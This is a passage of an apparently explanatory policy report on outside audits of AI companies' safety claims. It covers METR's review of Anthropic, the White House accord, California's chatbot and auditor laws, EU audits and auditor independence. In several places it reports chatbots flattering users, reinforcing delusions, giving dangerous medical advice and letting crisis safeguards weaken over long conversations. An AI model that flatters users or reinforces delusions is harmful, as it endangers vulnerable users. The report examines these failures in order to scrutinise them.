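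Access has varied since then. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

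Greater access did not mean that the public saw more. The reviewers disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

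Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised not to redact findings just because they were unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

The reviewers' access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed "plausible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor of mental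 health claims should likewise ask for the internal version of every published figure.

Leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what evaluators working inside AI companies should see or how they should report it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. METR could question a survey of 16 employees without reading any users' conversations, but an auditor checking OpenAI's claims about suicide would have to read some.

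## Which audits have companies promised or governments ordered?

Of the audits governments have ordered so far, only those required by a California law on children and companion chatbots clearly cover mental health. The first are not due until 1 January 2029. Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but none of their published commitments mentions mental health. Neither the law nor these promises require anyone to check OpenAI's figures on adults in distress.

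### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced that the heads of several AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on standards for reviewing AI systems. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies would carry out internal risk reviews and have external auditors examine the technology (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The White House did not release the full details that day. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other".

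The six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December with a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan, each company has until 31 December to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

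A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The accord sets no date for finishing the audit, and the published commitments do not specify what the auditor must examine, what access the auditor gets or who will read the findings. The internal standards are due a month after that deadline, so the auditor may start work with little to measure the company against.

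The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so it carries no legal penalty for a company that ignores it. A company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one would face some embarrassment, and a consumer protection agency might accuse it of misleading the public. But the promise is so vague that almost any audit would fulfill it, which makes this a weak threat.

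"Model safety" could include how chatbots reply to people in crisis, but a task force led by the head of US intelligence seems more likely to ask about cyberattacks than about emotional reliance. The makers of dedicated companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are not among the six signatories.

### California's law on children and companion chatbots

California's legislature considered two bills on this subject in 2026, SB 1119 and AB 2023, which a committee analysis in June called "virtually identical". Only SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, passed. The Senate gave it final approval by 39 votes to none, and the governor signed it on 10 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records no vote on AB 2023 after 13 August. AB 2023's author, Buffy Wicks, became one of three authors on SB 1119, according to *A Victory for Children*, from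 Sen. Steve Padilla's office.

From July 2027, an operator that admits users under 18 must have a protocol for children who express suicidal thoughts. It must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, from discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about a health concern, and from flattering the child excessively. Memory of past conversations is off by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, and a child can chat for at most two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. These rules address several failures that outside testers have found, including sycophancy.

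**Who needs an audit.** The law defines companion chatbots by what they can do, not by how companies market them, so ChatGPT probably counts as one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) seems to treat it as one, since its examples of harm from companion chatbots include a 16-year-old's conversations with ChatGPT.

An operator that excludes children does not need an audit. That would probably exempt Anthropic's Claude, which is for adults only. Until 2032, the law also exempts any operator whose gross revenue was less than $500 million in the previous year.

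The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later. The protections take effect 18 months before that deadline, so a company could operate for that long without an outside check. Later audits follow every two years. That cycle could skip many models, since OpenAI released at least five versions between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in late 2026.

The law partly deals with this by requiring an extra audit before any major change that increases the risk to children. But the operator decides in its own risk assessment whether the risk has increased. If it concludes that a new model is no more dangerous than the last, it can release the model without the extra audit.

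The auditor reports on whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law. The report must describe the safeguards and the tests of how well they work, but the law does not require the auditor to run new tests or examine a sample of conversations. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had a crisis protocol and had tested it on 500 prompts without knowing how often the protocol failed in real conversations with children.

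The law entitles auditors to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for their work. It is unclear whether this includes conversation logs. The law does not mention interviews with staff, which Maurice Chiodo considers the most important kind of access. A company can also make auditors read documents at its offices and limit the notes they take. An ambitious auditor might obtain something close to the level 2 access that Brundage and colleagues describe, but a company could probably comply by offering much less.

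The definition of harm is also open to dispute, because companies must assess the risk of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". A company might argue that a reasonable child would not come to believe that a chatbot was sending secret messages, even though children in the early stages of psychosis most need protection. The specific rules on self-harm and flattery don't have this limit.

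The operator writes a summary of the audit and sends it to California's attorney general within 30 business days of receiving the audit. A company officer must confirm that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The operator must also post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information from it. The report stays confidential, though the attorney general can use it to enforce the law.

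The public will therefore learn about each audit mainly from the audited company's description, which could leave out some findings. For example, METR published its own account of its review of Anthropic, and that is how readers learned that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Under the California law, an auditor who noticed something similar would put it in the full report, and the company would decide how much of that report to include in a high-level summary.

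Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The penalty would be harder to calculate for a missed audit than for a faulty crisis protocol, because a court would first have to decide which children the missed audit affected. Children and their parents can sue over actual harm from failures of the main protections, but not over a missed audit.

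An earlier version of AB 2023 would have required yearly audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis. The attorney general would have had to write the audit rules by 1 January 2028, and companies would have had to submit their first full reports within 180 days of those rules. If the attorney general had met the deadline, each large operator would have completed five audits by the end of 2032. The enacted law requires two, plus any audits before risky changes.

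The June version also gave approved researchers access to anonymized audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report summarizing every audit. Readers could have used that report to compare companies. Under the final law, they will have to collect the summaries from the companies' websites, and companies don't have to describe their audits in the same way.

### California's rules for auditors

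The governor signed two more general bills on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state designate AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedure for revoking it. The agency must also convene working groups, with AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, to help identify standards, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

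SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework." Each IVO will report to the agency and the legislature once a year, but only on its own methods, standards and funding. The public has no right under SB 813 to see what an IVO found at a company. An IVO can lose its designation if it misrepresents its work or becomes compromised. Developers face no liability just for failing to follow a standard.

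A developer might still want an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the company still has to defend what its system did. If parents sued over a teenager's death, for example, the company could show that an auditor had examined its crisis safeguards. The parents could reply that the audit covered an earlier model, or that the auditor had warned about the failure that occurred. If the legislature had made audits conclusive, companies would have had a reason to shop for lenient auditors.

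SB 813 covers the risks of AI systems in general, so an IVO could specialize in mental health. Whether any will do so depends partly on the agency's criteria, which don't exist yet.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date it will be illegal to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct on the registry's website. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

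SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term in the same way, the audits of children's chatbots will need a registered auditor. A voluntary audit of OpenAI's 65% improvement would not need one, because no state law requires that improvement.

Because of the dates in these laws, the first round of children's audits could fall outside AB 1405's detailed duties for auditors. The children's law leaves most of the rules on auditors' independence to AB 1405, whose detailed duties apply to registered auditors. Companies have to complete the first audits by the same day that registration becomes compulsory, so a company that finishes in December 2028 can use an unregistered auditor. The children's law does require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that will apply does little to explain what that means.

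### Illinois, Congress and the European Union

Illinois already requires more frequent audits than California. In July 2026 its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. These audits probably won't cover conversations about suicide or other distress, because the Illinois law resembles SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which is mainly about catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks.

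Congress has not ordered audits. Representative Lori Trahan's office has posted *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, whose definitions refer to a model's "catastrophic risks". That wording suggests a focus similar to SB 53's.

In December 2025, President Trump said there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI and that he would sign an executive order to limit state regulation. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order could not override state legislation, though Congress could. If Congress overrode state laws without requiring audits itself, the only AI audit requirements in the United States might disappear before the first audit in California took place.

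The European Union's AI Act covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots. It requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but not to undergo routine outside audits. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

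A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 asks its signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, including those to public health, which could include emotional dependence, but the code does not guarantee that an evaluator will look for it.

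### The attorneys general's letter

The most ambitious proposal for auditing mental health harms is a letter with no legal force. On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and companion chatbot makers that did not sign the White House accord. The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025).

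The attorneys general asked for safety tests before release, recall procedures, warnings on the screen where people type, and named executives responsible for the problem, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). They also wanted outside audits that state and federal regulators could review. Storyboard18 reports that the auditors could be academics or civil society groups. They would test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

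These audits would cover adults as well as children, and readers would not have to rely on a company's summary. But an auditor would need a better definition of the problem. Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, quotes the letter's definition of a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". By that standard, a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle has produced one. Counting such mistakes would reveal very little about whether the chatbot encourages delusions in its users.

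An OpenAI spokesperson told The Epoch Times that the company was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns. The spokesperson described the company's work on ChatGPT's training but did not mention audits. Microsoft declined to comment. Google and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, had not responded when Friedman's article appeared. None of the 13 companies seems to have publicly agreed to the audits by the January deadline.

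The letter also warned that inadequate safeguards might break existing state laws. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI on that theory in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Five of the eight (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the letter. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

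These are allegations, and proving that ChatGPT contributed to a particular injury will be difficult. But a lawsuit gives a state more influence over a company than a letter does. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. If OpenAI settled too, the states could ask for the audits they had failed to get by letter.

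### Should audits be compulsory?

The companies that most need checking can decline voluntary audits. Companies have good reason to invite an auditor when they expect a good result, and they can wait for a better model when they suspect a problem. Readers would then see a series of favorable audits and think better of the industry than they should. Steven Adler has the same worry about companies' own research.

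Mandatory audits can also help a company that wants to be audited. If only one company pays for an audit and publishes the bad news, competitors that have published nothing can advertise a clean record. In its response to the eight states, OpenAI asked for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". It did not ask for audits, but an audit requirement for all AI companies would fit that description.

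The Los Angeles Unified School District, a supporter of California's children's bills, welcomed outside oversight as a way to ensure the safeguards were "enforced and working as intended".

The opponents of AB 2023 included the California Chamber of Commerce, several technology trade groups and the state's society of certified public accountants, although the society's members might earn fees from such audits. The coalition objection that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes was about the bill's scope, not the audits themselves. The bill used the word "users" in places where it seemed to mean children, so it could have applied to services for adults only. The complaint was reasonable, and the enacted law limits most of its duties, including the audits, to operators that admit children.

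A harder objection is that nobody has agreed on what an auditor should test. A government that orders audits too early may write a poor method into law, and companies will then optimize for it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes a wider dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm.

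The report supports the approach of SB 53, which lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their evidence and gives government bodies the power to verify it. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which is a reason to build up the supply of competent auditors before relying on them heavily. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but its argument does not obviously favor the companies, since it argues for improving the state's ability to check them.

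The lack of settled standards is a better reason to start with narrow audits than to have none. An auditor can check whether OpenAI calculated its 65% correctly, or whether a crisis referral appeared when the company said it would, without a complete theory of chatbot safety. California's two-year interval is harder to defend because companies replace their models so quickly.

**Small companies.** Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of frontier audit costs $300,000–600,000. That is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 15–30% for a start-up that takes in $2 million, enough to close some companies and discourage others from starting. Auditing one small chatbot should cost less than auditing a frontier developer, but much of the work, such as drawing a sample and paying clinicians to read it, does not shrink in proportion to revenue.

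This justifies some relief for small companies, but California's threshold is very high. The committee's analysis refers to "thousands of knockoffs" of the leading companion chatbots, and few of those can be earning half a billion dollars a year. The knockoffs may also be riskier. In the MIT simulations, the role-play model Euryale did far worse than GPT-5, though one model is weak evidence about thousands of apps.

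A state could pay for black-box tests of small companies' chatbots and reserve full audits for those with bad results. Such tests cannot verify a company's internal figures, but most small companies don't publish any. A regulator could run the same few hundred conversations on every popular companion app for a small fraction of the cost of auditing them, without access to users' private messages.

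The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Outside audit | Timing | Mental health in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Promised, with no legal penalty | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | Not mentioned in the published commitments |
| California SB 813 | No developer has to take part | Optional, but relevant in court | Designation rules by 1 January 2028 | Possibly |
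| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Registration compulsory for covered audits | From 1 January 2029 | Depends on the audit |
| California SB 1119 (children's chatbots) | Operators that admit children; those under $500 million in revenue exempt until 2032 | Compulsory, with civil penalties | First by 1 January 2029, then every two years | Yes, for children |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Major frontier developers | Compulsory | Every year | Probably not |
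| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | No routine audit; the Commission can evaluate models | Fines possible since August 2026 | Possibly |
| Attorneys general's letter | None of the 13 recipients | Requested | Commitments sought by 16 January 2026 | Yes, for children and adults |

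## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

Under the White House accord and California's law on children and companion chatbots, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor can report honestly on a client that pays it, but in the best experiment on the subject, auditors were far more honest when someone other than the client chose them, paid them and rechecked their work. California's new rules for AI auditors require none of these measures.

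### How a company can influence its auditor

Suppose OpenAI hired a firm to check its claim that undesired replies about suicide fell by 65%. OpenAI could talk to several firms and pick the one that seemed easiest to satisfy. It could limit the job to short conversations, where chatbots do best, and decide which records and staff the auditor saw. If it could veto publication, as Anthropic could under its arrangement with METR in spring 2026, it could withhold a bad result. And if the auditor proved troublesome, OpenAI could hire another firm the next year.

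An auditor can be biased toward a client without taking a bribe or lying. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to resolve uncertainty in the client's favor, and mental health claims involve a lot of uncertainty. For example, when clinicians disagree about whether a reply is acceptable, an auditor can side with the more lenient ones in good faith.

The White House accord does little to prevent this. As Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review and still keep its promise. Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but she is right about the gap. Her proposed remedies,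 such as minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside quality reviews, would still leave the developer choosing and paying its assessor.

Personal ties can bias an auditor, as money can. Maurice Chiodo wants auditors to have more access to staff, but he also worries about the two becoming too close. Auditors have a desk and a badge, he told Krywko, and they go to the Friday drinks, until the people they have to criticize are almost friends. Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Talking to staff can help an auditor learn how a company arrived at a figure, but it can also make the auditor reluctant to embarrass the people who produced it.

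### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one usually cost to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

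Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors of this kind. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
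- They sent independent technicians, unannounced, to repeat about a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very low reading. The new system cut false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not explain the improvement. Factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

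The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but they had not tested this separately. The experiment does show that limiting how long an auditor can serve and threatening decertification were not enough, since Gujarat already did both.

Extra government inspections worked less well. According to Duflo and colleagues' project report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers also hired recently retired officials to inspect some factories, which doubled inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought that an inspection was too many steps away from a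 penalty to deter the factories.

Parts of this should carry over to chatbots. A technician can return to a smokestack within a few weeks and measure the same pollutant, but rechecking an audit of chatbot replies would require other clinicians to grade the same replies, and honest clinicians often disagree. A recheck could still reveal that an auditor had skipped conversations or miscounted failures. A bigger difference is that Gujarat's regulator often punished factories when it had evidence of violations, which gave them reason to fear an honest report, while the White House accord carries no threat of punishment.

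### What the EU's platform audits found

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer comparison because, unlike the AI Act, it requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot to face these rules. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

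The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. EU Reporter explains that the first platforms designated under the law had to undergo an audit within 16 months of their designation. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would be due by the end of 2027, a year before California's first audits of children's chatbots.

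The company hires the auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) too. The auditor must judge whether the company complies and recommend changes where it does not. The company must then publish the report (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). Companies must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health. For ChatGPT, those could include emotional dependence and bad replies to people in crisis. But because the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, its audits may concentrate on other matters.

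Auditors have given many passes, but they have also faulted the companies that pay them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that all 19 services audited in the first round, in 2024, except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that had published reports received negative opinions.

However, most audit opinions on individual obligations were positive. KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits, counted 72% of opinions as positive in the first round and 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages can't show whether platforms improved or auditors became more lenient.

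Auditors were most cautious about the duties on systemic risk, the part of the law that matters most for mental health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that X was the only one of the 19 companies to receive a negative opinion on these duties in the first round. Auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks, not whether its conclusions were right.

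Three large accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) did 17 of the first 19 audits. They often declined to give an opinion where the Commission was already investigating, saying it might have evidence they had not seen. EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason. Holznagel found nothing in the law that allows this, and the auditors left out the areas where an outside opinion would have been most useful.

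Under its contract with Meta, EY gave no opinions on how to interpret the law and let the company define ambiguous terms. A comparable audit of OpenAI would accept the company's own definition of an undesired reply and check only the arithmetic. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar exclusions. Such an exclusion omits an important part of a social network's service, and in a chatbot audit it would omit nearly everything that matters.

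Other researchers found inconsistent or incomplete checks. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that auditors judged eight platforms compliant with a rule on labeling commercial content, even though the auditors interpreted the rule in different ways. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. Chapman's main complaint in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025) is that without clear standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it.

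X's auditor in the first round, FTI Consulting, was the strictest. FTI gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating and found that X had failed to assess some of its risks properly. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation.

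Albert asks whether "audit capture" has already happened in this system. One case can't settle that, and X's reasons for changing auditors are not public. Companies can also have legitimate reasons to change, and some EU audit rules require it. But other auditors will have noticed that only two of the 19 companies changed auditors, and that one of them was X, which had the harshest report.

The DSA's record does not show that payment alone makes audits weak. FTI was also paid by the company it audited, yet it was the toughest auditor. Vague legal duties, the lack of agreed benchmarks and fear of contradicting the Commission would cause problems even for an auditor the state chose at random. Changing who pays is unlikely to help much if nobody has decided what the auditor should test.

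### Evaluators who take no fee

Some evaluators refuse payment from the companies they examine, as METR did when its staff worked at Anthropic. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. The letter asks AI companies to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that keep full editorial control. It rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not ordinary fees.

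*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many of the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the forum's own independence standard overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't remove the fear of losing access, because even an evaluator that takes no money needs the company to give it access for future evaluations.

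These ties give evaluators a motive for leniency, but they do not prove that anyone's findings were biased. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey in spring 2026 and received much deeper access that autumn. Excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would disqualify many of the people who know how these systems work. Bak-Coleman's point about access is the hardest to answer because a charity cannot solve the problem by raising more money, though a law entitling evaluators to return would solve it.

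### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy deals with a different source of influence, and most of them have drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | Main cost or drawback | Do SB 813 and AB 1405 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Needs a large pool of qualified auditors | No |
| Common fund | Dependence on one client's fees | A levy, and a trustworthy body to manage it | No |
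| Guaranteed term | Dismissal after a bad report | The company may be stuck with a poor auditor | No |
| Duty to publish | Suppression of bad findings | Risks to privacy and trade secrets; more guarded wording | No |
| Ban on selling other services | Fear of losing a consulting client | Fewer eligible firms | Not outright, but AB 1405 bars interests likely to impair independence |
| Random rechecks | Careless or false reports | Paying for some of the work twice | No |
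| Government inspectors | Commercial pressure | Public money, scarce experts and possible political pressure | No |

**Choosing and paying the auditor.** The closest American proposal to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. Raising the money should be easy. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of a level 2 audit at $1 million, so auditing all six signatories of the White House accord once a year would cost at least $6 million. But the proposed fees are optional, so a company could stay out.

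Finding enough auditors would be harder. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but an audit of mental health claims needs clinicians, statisticians and engineers who understand large language models. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If only three teams in the country could do the work, random assignment would achieve little, though it would still stop a company from always choosing the most lenient team.

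A common fund would also help small evaluators. Many depend heavily on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, and a firm with two clients could lose much of its income by offending one of them.

A maximum term, such as Gujarat's three-year limit, keeps an auditor from becoming too comfortable with the company, but it also regularly lets the company look for a more lenient one. A guaranteed term protects the auditor from dismissal but allows more time for friendships to form. If X had been required to keep FTI for three years, it would have faced the same critical auditor in the second round. A fixed, nonrenewable term would combine both protections, but a new auditor would need training every few years.

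**Publication and rechecks.** A duty to publish works best when the auditor writes the public version, but California's law on children's chatbots has the company write the summary. Of all these remedies, rechecks might achieve the most for the effort. If clinicians spent 2,000 hours grading for an audit, rechecking a fifth of that work would add only 400 hours.

California's SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but forbids payment that depends on the result, according to GovBuddy. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The payment rule prevents abuses such as a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't remove the incentive that Duflo and colleagues blamed for false reports in Gujarat, which was the auditor's wish to keep the client. An auditor whose fee is the same whatever it finds can still expect to lose next year's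 contract if it reports too many problems.

AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to seek or accept a job with a client while auditing it. It also bars them from auditing a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier draft, preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), would have made auditors wait 12 months after auditing a company before joining it, and 12 months after leaving a company before auditing it. The enacted version lets auditors apply for a job with a client as soon as the audit ends.

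The law exempts licensed accountants from some of its independence rules if they meet certain conditions, according to CalMatters. This isn't necessarily a loophole, because accountants have their own professional rules. But large accounting firms carried out most of the DSA audits and were cautious in them, so it is worth watching how California applies the exemption.

California's Government Operations Agency could still ask for more when it writes the criteria for designating IVOs, because the law sets only the minimum it must consider. The agency could probably favor auditors that accept random rechecks or publish their own findings. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy, as the Gujarat researchers did, might also be compatible with SB 813, because the bonus would depend on the recheck, not on whether the company passed.

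### Are weak audits worse than none?

A bad audit can do harm if people believe it. A parent who reads that a chatbot has passed an independent audit may supervise a child less closely. A company could also cite the audit in court, where SB 813 makes some audits relevant evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

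The Center for Democracy and Technology's warnings imply that useful assessments must examine the most important ways a system can cause harm and cover the harms that most affect people. They must also use tests that measure what they are supposed to, which the center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls "notoriously difficult". An audit of only chatbots' first replies to explicit statements about suicide would fail these conditions because it would miss the long conversations in which safeguards weaken.

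New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a common example of an audit law that failed. Since July 2023 it has required employers to commission and publish bias audits of certain tools, but the Ada Lovelace Institute could identify only around 20 employers that had done so. The law also let companies keep using a tool after an audit showed it was biased, as long as they published the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) draws a lesson from the case about how much discretion lawmakers should leave to the companies they regulate. The case shows that an audit law can achieve very little, but it is weaker evidence that audits create false assurance, because there were few audits for anyone to trust.

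A lenient audit can mislead people who trust it too much. Suppose half of all safety claims are true, and an auditor approves every true claim but catches only one false claim in five. Out of 100 claims, the auditor approves 90, of which 50 are true, so approval raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to only 56%. An auditor who caught four false claims in five would raise it to 83%. People who know how lenient the first auditor is can still learn a little from the approval, but anyone who takes it as proof would have been better off without it. Random rechecks would give the public an estimate of each auditor's error rate, which is another reason to pay for them.

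Outsiders learned new things even from the disappointing DSA audits. Holznagel, one of the system's sharper critics, learned that Facebook's threshold for temporarily blocking repeat offenders started at seven violations in a year, which he thought surprisingly generous. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* called the reports the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. Because the law required publication, researchers could compare the auditors' methods and identify what they had skipped.

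The risk that audits give false assurance is a poor reason to wait for perfect auditors. This objection is strongest against private audits that end in a certificate, and weakest against published audits that state which model was tested, over what period and with which tests, and what was left out.

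## What must companies report to the public under existing law?

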